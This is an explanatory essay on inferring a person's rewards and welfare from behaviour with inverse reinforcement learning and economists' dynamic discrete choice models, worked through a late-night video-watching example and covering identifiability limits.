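# Inferring human welfare from behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, and what short-term impulses do to the inference

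## Behaviour, reward and welfare

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers the goal that would explain a person's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, which is a number for each outcome (in chess, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Nobody can write down such numbers for most human activities, so IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward. Economists have long done something very similar under other names, and many of them treat the reward they recover as a measure of how well off people are. Impulse complicates this use of the reward, because people sometimes do things they would rather not do.

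Suppose a person finishes a video at eleven each evening, then either watches another and wakes up tired or goes to bed and wakes up rested. An observer logs a hundred evenings and finds that the person watched another video on 75 of them. The log shows that the person usually watches another. Can the observer also conclude that the person wants to do so, even with the tired mornings that follow, and that the person is better off for it?

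### The evening as a decision problem

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL and its counterpart in economics, the study of people who choose repeatedly among a few options. Both fields describe such a person with the same mathematical model, a Markov decision process, which has five parts.

The *states* are the situations the person can be in, which here are an evening, a rested morning and a tired morning. The *actions* are what the person can do in each state. In the evening they can watch or go to bed, and in the morning they can only get up. The *transitions* give the probability of each next state. In the simplest version, watching always leads to a tired morning, going to bed always leads to a rested one, and every morning leads to another evening. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and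 action, so anything in the past that still matters must be part of the state. If a third late night in a row hurts more than the first, the observer needs states that include how many late nights came just before.

The fourth part is the *reward function*, which assigns each state and action a number for how much it matters to the person at that moment. In an invented example with arbitrary units, watching another video gets 2, going to bed 0, a rested morning 0 and a tired morning −3. The last part is the *discount factor*, usually written γ, which sets how much less a reward counts if it arrives one step later.

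A person's *policy* is the probability that they take each action in each state. (Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations.) The person in the example watches with a probability of about 0.75, which an observer can estimate by counting. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that the share of visits to a state on which the person takes an action converges to the true probability as the log grows, provided that the person keeps returning to the state and the policy stays the same. The observer can estimate transition probabilities in the same way, but not the reward function, which the log does not record.

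### Exponential discounting

The standard model gives the tired morning less weight because it comes after the video. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its size. Economists took this rule, called exponential discounting, from an article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write the weight as (1/(1+ρ))ᵏ, where ρ is the person's discount rate, so γ is 1/(1+ρ). In this example, γ is 0.9 for each step from evening to morning or from morning to evening. That is far too steep for a real person, since a reward a week away would count for less than a quarter of its size, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

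Under exponential discounting, the comparison between two dated rewards depends only on the gap between them, not on how far off they both are. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, gives the example of someone who is indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 euros in a year. That person must also be indifferent between 1,000 euros in five years and 1,100 euros in six. In the evening, the video has weight 1 and the tired morning has weight 0.9. Seen from the morning before, the weights are 0.9 and 0.81, which are in the same ratio. So someone who discounts exponentially and decides over breakfast to go to bed at eleven will still want to when eleven comes, unless something new has turned up in the meantime. Samuelson had noticed that his spender makes the same decision at each instant as in a plan drawn up at the start.

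Frederick and colleagues trace the older tradition back to John Rae, a Scottish economist who in 1834 explained people's willingness to wait by several motives. Concern for one's heirs and the capacity for self-restraint make people more willing to wait. The uncertainty of life, the excitement of an immediately available pleasure and the discomfort of putting it off make them less willing. Samuelson's formula combines all of these into the one number ρ. It also treats the satisfaction of each period as independent of every other period, so last night's dinner should not affect a choice between Italian and Thai food tonight. A Markov decision process can relax this independence assumption by including last night's dinner in the state.

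### The value of an action

The reward for watching does not say whether watching is worth it, because the tired morning has to come off. The figure that takes both into account is the *Q-value*, the value of taking an action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. The sum runs over all possible next states. V(s′) is the value of arriving in s′, which is the highest Q-value available there. The equation defines Q-values in terms of each other, but exactly one set of values satisfies it when γ is below 1.

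In the example, both actions lead back to the same kind of evening after one morning, so everything from the next evening onwards adds the same amount to both Q-values and can be ignored when comparing them. The remaining terms are 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7 for watching and 0 for going to bed. A person with these rewards who takes the action with the higher Q-value therefore goes to bed.

But the person in the log usually watches. An observer who keeps the discount factor and the reward of −3 for a tired morning must then raise the reward for the video above 2.7. If it is 4, for instance, watching is better by 1.3. This is a small example of inverse reinforcement learning. The observer had to assume that the person chooses according to the Q-values, and had to get the discount factor and the −3 from another source.

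If one action is better and the person always takes the better action, they watch on all hundred evenings or on none, so the word "usually" still needs explaining. Economists in Rawat and Rust's tradition suppose that the person knows things the observer cannot see, such as that the last episode ended on a cliffhanger. Many IRL researchers instead assume that the person chooses with some randomness, so that better actions are more likely but none is certain. Either way, the observer needs a rule for getting from a reward function to a policy, called the *behaviour model*, which may include mistakes and biases as well as good sense.

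### Choice, reward and welfare

In ordinary speech the person has a preference for watching. The word runs together three things that an observer has to keep apart.

One is what the person chooses, the 75 evenings out of a hundred. This is a fact about behaviour and nothing more.

Another is the *inferred reward*, the reward function that best explains those choices under some behaviour model. The observer can use it to predict behaviour in circumstances that the log doesn't cover. Suppose that the person's employer moves the start of work from eight to ten, so that the person loses less sleep after a late night. The log holds no evenings under the new hours, but the observer can change the transitions and use the reward function to calculate what the person would do. Cao and colleagues stress that this demands much more than imitation does. Any reward that produces the person's present habits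 is good enough for copying them, but the observer may need the person's actual reward to predict behaviour in changed circumstances.

The third is welfare, which is how well the person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in goods such as health and friendship that are good for a person whether or not they want them. On any of these views, someone who had the complete log and a reward function that predicted it perfectly could still reasonably ask whether the late nights are good for the person.

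Two applications that Rawat and Rust describe show how the second and third are combined in practice. Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Their aim was to recommend better routes, and the fitted function improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Gillingham and colleagues also used their estimates to judge welfare. They estimated what Danish car owners want from their cars under one of the world's highest taxes on new vehicles, then predicted the effects of tax rates with no close precedent in the country's history. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most citizens better off, as measured by the same utility function that they used to explain the purchases.

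Frederick and colleagues note that economists, too, often take a person's utility in a period to be their well-being in that period, and that they adopted Samuelson's 1937 formula for discounted utility almost at once as a standard for judging public projects. Samuelson had rejected that reading in the article that introduced the formula, writing that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed".

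### From revealed preference to machines

The inference from choices to preferences also comes largely from Samuelson. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he complained that explaining purchases by psychological utility was circular, because the evidence that something has utility for a person is that the person buys it. He proposed starting from the purchases and requiring only that they be consistent. Someone who takes A when B is also affordable should not, on another occasion, take B when A is affordable. Economists came to call this approach revealed preference. On its strictest reading, a preference is just a pattern of choice.

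The 1937 article is closer to IRL, because its choices unfold over time. In Fievet's reconstruction, a person receives a sum of money at the start of a period, spends it gradually, and earns interest at a rate r on what is left. Samuelson assumed that the person discounts future utility at a constant rate π and spends so as to maximise the discounted total. A euro held back until date t grows by a factor of e^(rt), but the utility it buys is discounted by a factor of e^(−πt). Under the best spending plan, the last euro must add the same discounted utility whichever date it is held until, so the marginal utility of spending at date t is proportional to e^((π−r)t). An observer who tracks the person's spending can therefore work out what an extra euro was worth at each level of spending, and add these amounts up into a utility function. To find π, Samuelson suggested looking for the interest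 rate at which the person spends at an even pace. In IRL terms, he assumed a behaviour model, took the spending as the observed policy, and recovered the utility function as the reward.

Engineers came to the problem separately. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could infer the objective a controller minimises by observing how it steers. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the general question for machine learning. The task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its body and surroundings. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell supplied the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations,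 and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Inferring a person's welfare from a record of their behaviour extends the second use. It is demanding because the inferred reward must itself be accurate, whereas a robot that has learned to drive well has served its purpose even if its reward differs slightly from the instructor's.

### The argument in four premises

The route from the log to the person's welfare can be set out as an argument.

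1. The person's behaviour comes from a reward function through some way of choosing.
2. The observer knows that way of choosing.
3. Given that way of choosing, the behaviour fixes the reward function closely enough.
4. That reward function measures the person's welfare.

If all four conditions hold, an observer with a log of enough evenings can tell whether the person is better off watching or going to bed.

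The first premise requires only that some reward function, together with some rule for acting on it, produces the choices in the log. The person doesn't have to calculate anything, and the rule may be a sloppy one. The second premise is about the rule. An observer who assumes the person plans carefully will draw different conclusions from the same 75 evenings than one who assumes the person is half asleep.

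What counts as "closely enough" in the third premise depends on what the observer wants to know. The observer can tell whether the person gains from another video by knowing only whether its reward exceeds the discounted loss from a tired morning. Estimating how much the person would gain from a later start at work also requires knowing the sizes of the rewards and losses. Researchers call a reward *identifiable* when unlimited data would determine it, and *partially identifiable* when the data would only narrow it down to a set of candidates.

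The first three premises are about what explains the person's behaviour, while the fourth is about what is good for the person. Someone can therefore accept the first three and reject the fourth without contradiction.

Impulse can enter this argument at more than one point. Suppose the person decides at breakfast to be in bed by eleven that night, but at eleven starts another video. A person who discounts exponentially and always takes the better action would not do this if their rewards stayed the same and they learned nothing new. The observer might attribute the reversal to how the person chooses, for instance to extra weight on whatever is happening now, in which case the problem is with the second premise. Or the observer might suppose that a second reward determines the person's choices once the next video is on the screen. The first premise then has to be restated for two rewards,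 and applying the fourth requires deciding which of them counts.

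## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from choices

An observer with a log of a person's evenings and a behaviour model still needs a procedure for inferring a reward function from them. Researchers published four influential procedures between 2000 and 2008. They differ mainly in how capable the observer assumes the person is, from planning flawlessly to merely choosing well more often than badly.

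### A person who never makes a mistake

Ng and Russell started with a perfect planner. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* they characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, and the characterisation turns out to be a list of inequalities. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate it. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

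(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here r is a list of rewards, one for each state, because in this version the reward depends only on the state. P* is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j under the observed policy. Pₐ is the same table for the alternative action, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor.

The product (I − γP*)⁻¹ r gives the value of each state, in total discounted reward, to someone who follows the observed policy. Multiplying by Pₐ gives the expected value of the next state if the person takes action a once and then returns to their usual policy. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from the policy leads to a higher expected value. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) connect this with Q-values, since the observed action in every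 state must have a Q-value at least as high as that of any other action.

Suppose that the person with the videos watched another one on all hundred evenings. If actions can carry rewards too, the condition comes down to a single line:

r(watch) + 0.9 r(tired) ≥ r(bed) + 0.9 r(rested)

One inequality cannot settle four unknowns, and setting all of them to zero satisfies it. Ng and Russell therefore added two rules of thumb. They preferred rewards that make the observed action beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. The observer maximises

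Σ [Q(s, a*) − Q(s, next best)] − λ Σ |r|

subject to the inequalities and to a cap on the size of any reward. The first sum runs over the states, a* is the observed action in each, and the second sum adds up the sizes of all the rewards. The observer chooses λ, which sets how heavily large rewards count against a candidate. This is a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly and exactly.

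Inverse reinforcement learning can work well. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a simulated 16-by-16 grid, giving it the complete optimal policy as input. In 1.65 seconds, it returned a reward whose cosine similarity to the true one was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and a random reward would score around 0. The best action under the recovered reward matched the best action under the true one in 94 per cent of the squares.

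For the hundred late nights, though, the same rules of thumb give an odd answer. If λ is below 0.9, the best solution gives the video and the tired morning the highest permitted reward, because a taste for tiredness widens the gap in value between watching and going to bed, just as a taste for videos does. If λ is between 0.9 and 1, both mornings get zero, and if it is above 1, everything gets zero. The rules of thumb pick one reward out of many, but they contain no information about the person.

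In the example log, the person sometimes watched and sometimes went to bed in what the observer records as the same state. If every choice was optimal, both actions must have the same Q-value, so the observer has to conclude that the person is indifferent, whether they watched on 55 evenings or 95. In larger problems, conflicting choices can rule out almost every reward function. Zhu and colleagues warn that when someone alternates between conflicting goals, the programme is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere.

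### Matching what the person collects

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use imperfect demonstrations by asking for less. They wanted a machine to learn a skill such as driving, which they could do competently themselves but could not write down as a reward function. (The true reward in driving, they suggest in a footnote, is perhaps "personal happiness", and the practical problem is to express it in terms of the states.)

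They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of a state, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. In symbols, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists how much each one counts. The central quantity in their method is the discounted total of each feature that a policy π collects on average:

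μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The sum runs over time steps t, sₜ is the state at step t, and E averages over chance. Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the policy's feature expectations. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of the policy is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights.

The algorithm uses this in rounds. It starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and looks for new weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin. It stops when that margin falls below a small number ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that this happens after a limited number of rounds. They also proved that some mixture of the computed policies and the starting one scores within ε of the expert on the expert's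 own unknown reward, even if the expert is not optimal.

In the example of the evenings, with videos and tired mornings as the features, a machine would satisfy the guarantee by reproducing the person's pattern of late nights. This holds whether the person loves the videos or regrets every one, because the standard is the person's own performance. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward. An observer therefore cannot use it to learn whether the person would be better off in bed.

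### Scoring a guess against the log

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the reward itself and allowed the person to make mistakes. They assumed that the person is trying to maximise total reward, and that their policy does not change over time. The person does not always succeed, but the higher an action's Q-value, the more likely they are to take it:

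P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/β)

P(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and exp is the exponential function. The sum runs over every action b available in that state, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β is the noise scale. Ramachandran and Amir use its inverse, α, which they describe as the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose well. This rule is called *Boltzmann choice*. If one of two actions is better by 1 unit, a person with a β of 0.1 takes it almost every time, while a person with a β of 10 takes it about 52.5% of the time.

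The observer can use this rule to calculate how probable the log would be under any reward function, and look for the one that makes the log most probable. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) uses this as its standard method for rational choosers before adapting it to people with two competing rewards. The method has five steps.

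1. Guess a reward function.
2. Solve the decision problem to find the Q-values under that guess.
3. Turn the Q-values into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann formula.
4. Score the guess by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of the actions that the person actually took. The score is always negative, and closer to zero is better.
5. Revise the guess and repeat until the score stops improving.

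The person in the log watched a video on 75 evenings out of 100, but we will use 73 because it makes the arithmetic simpler. The observer sets β to 1 and keeps the earlier figures: a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of −3 for a tired morning, and 0 for going to bed and for a rested morning. The only unknown is the reward for the video.

| Guess for the video's reward | Q(watch) − Q(bed) | Probability of watching | Score |
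|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.7 | 0.33 | −91.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.79 | −59.2 |
| 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.73 | −58.3 |

A guessed reward of 2 predicts 33 late nights, but the log shows 73, so the observer raises the guess. A reward of 4 predicts 79, so the observer lowers it slightly. At 3.7 the prediction matches the log, and no other guess fits noticeably better.

With only two actions there is a shortcut. Dividing the formula for watching by the formula for going to bed cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

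ln[P(watch) / P(bed)] = [Q(watch) − Q(bed)] / β

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of watching. For 73 evenings of watching and 27 of going to bed, it is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If the noise scale is 1, watching is therefore worth about 1 unit more than going to bed.

That 1 is a difference in total value, with the tired morning already taken off, and it is not yet a reward for anything. Written out, it is

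r(watch) − r(bed) + 0.9 [r(tired) − r(rested)] = 1

The log determines only the ratio of the Q-value difference to the noise scale. The observer inferred a reward of 3.7 for the video by assuming a reward of −3 for the tired morning. Assuming −1 would have given 1.9 for the video, and assuming −10 would have given 10. All three versions predict 73 late nights. The observer also assumed the noise scale, and setting it at 2 would have given a Q-value difference of 2 instead of 1.

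### From a best guess to a range

Ramachandran and Amir did not stop at the best-scoring reward. They argued that a typical problem contains too little information for a single answer, and used Bayes' theorem to work out how plausible every candidate is:

P(R | log) ∝ P(log | R) × P(R)

The Boltzmann formula gives P(log | R), the probability of the observed choices under the reward function R. P(R) is the prior, or how plausible the observer found R before seeing the log. The left-hand side is the posterior, or how plausible the observer finds R after seeing it. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

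An observer who starts with no view about the video's reward, but is sure of everything else, can be fairly confident from these evenings that it lies between about 3.3 and 4.1. A thousand evenings in the same proportions would narrow this to between about 3.6 and 3.8. But if the observer is also unsure of the −3, and thinks the reward for a tired morning could be anywhere from −1 to −10, the plausible rewards for the video range from about 2 to about 10, no matter how many evenings are logged.

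The prior makes explicit what the linear programme did by rule of thumb. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior if the observer has no idea what to expect, one concentrated near zero if most states probably do not matter, and one that favours very high and very low rewards if the task has a definite goal. They also show that Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward in the special case where the expert is perfect, the observer knows the whole policy, and the prior is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. They prefer the average of the posterior, because the posterior usually has several peaks and the highest may not be representative.

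Computing that average is laborious because every candidate reward requires its own Q-values. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes small random steps from one reward function to a neighbouring one and keeps track of the best policy for the current reward. It solves the decision problem again only when a step changes which actions are best, and it starts from the old policy. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated agent had nearly finished learning the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, the inferred rewards were substantially closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's method. Both agents were programs built to pursue a fixed reward, so the experiment could not show whether people choose the way the model assumes.

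### Probabilities for whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took up a problem in Abbeel and Ng's approach. Many different mixtures of policies lead to the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng had no principle for choosing between them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the least committal one. Among all the ways of spreading probability over a person's possible paths that match the observed feature totals, they took the one with the highest entropy, which is a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. If every path leads to a predictable result, this gives

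P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

A path ζ is a sequence of states and actions, such as a drive from home to work. f_ζ lists the total of each feature along the path and θ lists the features' weights, so θ · f_ζ is the path's total reward. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f_ζ) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

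To find the weights, the observer compares how much of each feature the person's paths contain with how much the model predicts. The observer raises a feature's weight if the paths contain more than predicted and lowers it if they contain less. The same correction moved the guess for the video from 2 towards 3.7. When the two totals match for every feature, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies to the model.

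The maximum-entropy model looks like the step-by-step Boltzmann rule above applied to whole paths, but the two can give different probabilities. Suppose that at eleven the person can go to bed or open an app that offers two videos, and that all three outcomes are equally good. Under the Boltzmann rule, going to bed and opening the app have the same Q-value, so the person goes to bed half the time and watches each video a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each outcome a probability of one third, so the person opens the app on two evenings out of three. Ziebart and colleagues make the same point with three routes between two places, and object that under the step-by-step rule, a route's probability depends on where the roads branch.

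The choice of model also affects the inferred reward. If the person opens the app on two evenings out of three, an observer using the maximum-entropy model concludes that the three options are equally good. An observer using the step-by-step rule mistakes the number of options in the app for a preference for them, and concludes that the app is worth 0.69 more than bed, since the log-odds are ln 2.

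Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and used them to predict the rest from the start and end points alone. On average, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3 per cent for the step-by-step rule and 72.4 per cent for a simple estimate of the fastest route. The advantage over the step-by-step rule is statistically significant but small, and it is only an advantage in predicting where the drivers went. Ziebart and colleagues had no independent measure of what the drivers wanted, so they could not check the weights against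 it.

### The economists' version

Economists had developed nearly the same calculation two decades earlier. In 1987 John Rust published a study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher had to decide whether to replace a bus's engine or keep running it. Rust guessed the costs of running and replacing engines, solved for the value of each decision at each mileage, and turned these values into probabilities of replacement. He then scored the guess against the company's records and revised it. These are the five steps of the likelihood method. Economists call the approach *dynamic discrete choice*.

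Rust, however, attributed the randomness to hidden information instead of mistakes. In his model, each action's reward includes a term, ε, that the person sees and the observer does not. It might reflect how a particular engine sounds, for example. Rust assumed these terms are independent draws from a type 1 extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. If the distribution has scale β, the probability that action a turns out to be the best is exactly exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/β), which is the Boltzmann formula again.

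The Q-values inside the formula are slightly different. Someone who expects to learn something new before each decision benefits from having options, because any of them might turn out to be unusually attractive. The value of arriving in a state is then

V(s) = β ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β)

plus a constant, instead of the highest Q-value available there. With a β of 1, two equally good options are together worth ln 2, or 0.69, more than one of them alone. That is why Rust's model agrees with the maximum-entropy model about the app with two videos. A later version of maximum-entropy IRL, which uses *causal entropy* to handle uncertain outcomes, has the same formula for V(s). The formula can overstate the value of choice, though, since it treats a second video as a fresh chance of finding something good even if it is nearly identical to the first.

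In the original example, watching and going to bed both lead to the same next evening, so the extra value of having options cancels out, and the 73 late nights give a reward difference of 1 on either account. The accounts differ on the other 27 evenings. Suppose the inferred reward measures welfare, and someone offers the person a device that always plays the next video. If the 27 early nights were mistakes, each left the person 1 unit worse off, and the device would make them better off by an average of 0.27 units an evening. If the person had good reasons on those nights that the log does not contain, the device would make them worse off. Choosing freely is worth ln(e + 1), or 1.31, and always watching is worth 1, so they would lose 0.31 units an evening. The behaviour and the inferred rewards are the same in both cases, so the observer cannot tell whether to recommend the device without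 deciding whether the noise represents mistakes or unrecorded reasons.

### Larger problems and real subjects

The second step of the likelihood method takes most of the computing time, because each new guess at the reward requires solving a decision problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampling method that needs much simpler calculations at each step and scales better than PolicyWalk with the number of states. It also handles continuous states, such as the position and speed of a car, without requiring the observer to assume a shape for the posterior.

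The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how other researchers made the reward function more flexible by replacing the weighted sum of features with neural networks, which can learn from raw data which aspects of a situation matter. The Google Maps reward function is part of this work. MTRec, a recommender system, applies IRL to its users' behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues designed their method for psychologists and neuroscientists, who use IRL to estimate what drives a person or an animal in an experiment. Most current methods improve an estimate of the reward gradually and can get stuck at different answers, which is a problem if later experiments depend on the result. Zhu and colleagues therefore returned to Ng and Russell's formulation, which is *convex*, meaning that any solution that cannot be improved by small changes is the best one overall. They extended it to subjects whose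 behaviour is inconsistent. They divide the record into stretches, assume that the subject pursued a single goal within each, and infer a separate reward for every stretch. They demonstrated this on a simulated snake that chases one target after another around a 48-by-48 grid. They gave the program the times at which the target changed, but with real subjects, researchers would first have to estimate those times from the data.

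Inverse reinforcement learning still needs a behaviour model, which describes how a person's reward leads to their choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies three standard models: perfect optimality, Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy. In their usual form, all three assume that the person understands the consequences of each action and discounts the future exponentially. The last two allow for mistakes, but make them less likely the more reward they lose. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data simulated under such assumptions. More computing power does not correct this mismatch. If someone resolves at breakfast to be in bed by eleven, then gives in and stays up watching a video, an observer using any of the three models will still count the late night as evidence that the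 video was worth it.

Zhu and colleagues' extension lets the reward differ between stretches of behaviour, but still assumes that the subject chooses optimally within each one. If the person had a week of late nights followed by a week of early ones, and the observer split the log there, the method would look for one reward that favours watching and another that favours going to bed. The observer could then explain both weeks, but would not know which reward to use to judge how well the person's life is going.

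## Which rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the observer has the right behaviour model, in which the person discounts exponentially by 0.9 per step and follows the Boltzmann rule with a noise scale of 1. Suppose also that the log is long enough to determine every choice probability exactly. In practice, nobody knows how rationally a person chooses, and people don't discount exponentially, but these assumptions leave only the third premise to examine, which is that behaviour determines the reward closely enough.

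A reward function is identifiable if no other reward function would produce the same policy, and only partially identifiable if others would. Skalse and Abate write the behaviour model as a function f from rewards to policies and group all reward functions so that R₁ and R₂ are together exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). The observer can learn which group the person's reward function belongs to, but not which member of the group it is.

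Skalse and Abate also describe the purpose of the inference as a function, g, where g(R) is whatever the observer wants to work out from the reward R, such as a bedtime recommendation. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), because every reward that fits the behaviour then gives the same answer.

### Zero rewards, units and background reward

No experiment removes all the ambiguity. If the observer assumes perfect choice, a reward of zero everywhere fits every possible log, because a person to whom nothing matters can't make a mistake. Amin and Singh point out that this remains true however many environments the observer tries. Assuming Boltzmann choice does rule out the zero reward here, because a person to whom nothing mattered would watch another video on half the evenings, and the person in the log did so on 73 out of 100.

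An observer also cannot infer the scale of the rewards from a perfect chooser's behaviour, because doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. Under Boltzmann choice, the observer can infer the scale, but only relative to the noise scale.

Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change any choice under either model. Amin and Singh compare this to background reward that the person gets for free, and argue that such differences are superficial because they never affect behaviour. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but the differences matter a great deal for welfare. Rewards with 100 added to every evening and every morning describe a very good life, and rewards with 100 subtracted describe a very bad one, yet the person watches on 73 evenings in both cases. So choices can show at most that one option is better for someone than another, not that either is good.

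### Moving reward between tonight and tomorrow

The late nights themselves are ambiguous too, because the inferred reward for the video depends on the assumed cost of a tired morning. Let w be the first and c the second, with going to bed and waking rested both at zero. Log-odds of 1 then require

w − 0.9c = 1

A person who mildly enjoys the video and doesn't mind being tired (w = 1, c = 0) satisfies this equation. So does a person who loves the video and hates being tired (w = 10, c = 10).

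The general form of this trade is called *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the reward may depend on the next state, s′, as well as on the current state s and the action a. Starting from state s₀, the added terms have a discounted total of

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

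The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, and the terms far in the future shrink towards zero. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the person starts but not on what they do. All the Q-values in a given state therefore change by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same, and so do the Boltzmann probabilities.

Setting Φ to 10 for a tired morning and to zero for every other state turns the first person's rewards into the second's. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for an evening that leads to a tired morning, and subtracts 10 in the morning. On work nights watching always leads to a tired morning, so the observer can count the 9 as part of the reward for the video. The reward for the video then rises from 1 to 10, and the penalty for the tired morning rises from 0 to 10.

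Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits a policy. In the notation used so far, it is

r(s, a) = β ln P(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The observer can choose any values v(s) for the states, and the formula gives exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy. (Cao and colleagues use the version of the model in which having options adds to a state's value.) An observer who believes that waking up tired is the most valuable state in this person's day can therefore construct a reward function that matches this belief and fits the log perfectly.

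Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. The log gives only one equation for the four rewards, because in the mornings the person can only get up. That leaves three free numbers, one for each state.

### What the person never gets to choose

The observer can infer rewards only from choices, so they learn nothing about situations that never arise. If the person has never spent an evening without a phone in the house, the log contains no information about what such an evening would be worth to them. Chance outcomes cause a similar problem. Suppose half of all videos turn out well and half badly, and the person can't tell which in advance. A reward of 4 for a good video and 0 for a bad one leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 2 for either, because only the average affects the decision. Skalse and Abate prove that under Boltzmann choice two reward functions produce the same policy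 exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by changes like this that keep every action's expected reward the same, or by both.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider variables that change regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather or the stock market. They prove that if the situation includes such a variable, the observer cannot recover the full reward function from any number of people. A person may be miserable whenever it rains, but if rain makes every option equally worse, they will make the same choices as someone who doesn't notice it.

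The time of day is such a variable, since morning follows evening whether or not the person watches. No record of their choices can show whether they enjoy their mornings more than their evenings. An observer who only wants to advise on bedtime doesn't need to know this. But the result severely limits any attempt to infer how well a person's whole life goes from their choices, because illness, bereavement and war can affect welfare more than anything the person decides.

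### An evening before a free morning

The observer can separate w from c by finding evenings when c is known to be absent. Suppose the person can sleep in on some mornings, and on those mornings wakes up rested whatever time they went to bed. The log-odds of watching are w on the evening before such a morning, and w − 0.45c before a later start at work, which halves the chance of a tired morning.

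| Reward for the video (w) | Cost of a tired morning (c) | Log-odds before a normal start | Log-odds before a later start | Log-odds before a free morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 1 | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |

With log-odds of 1, the person goes to bed early on about 27% of free evenings. With log-odds of 10, they do so on about one in 22,000. An observer can tell these two people apart after a few weekends. In general, to get c, the observer subtracts the log-odds before a normal start from the log-odds before a free morning and divides the difference by 0.9.

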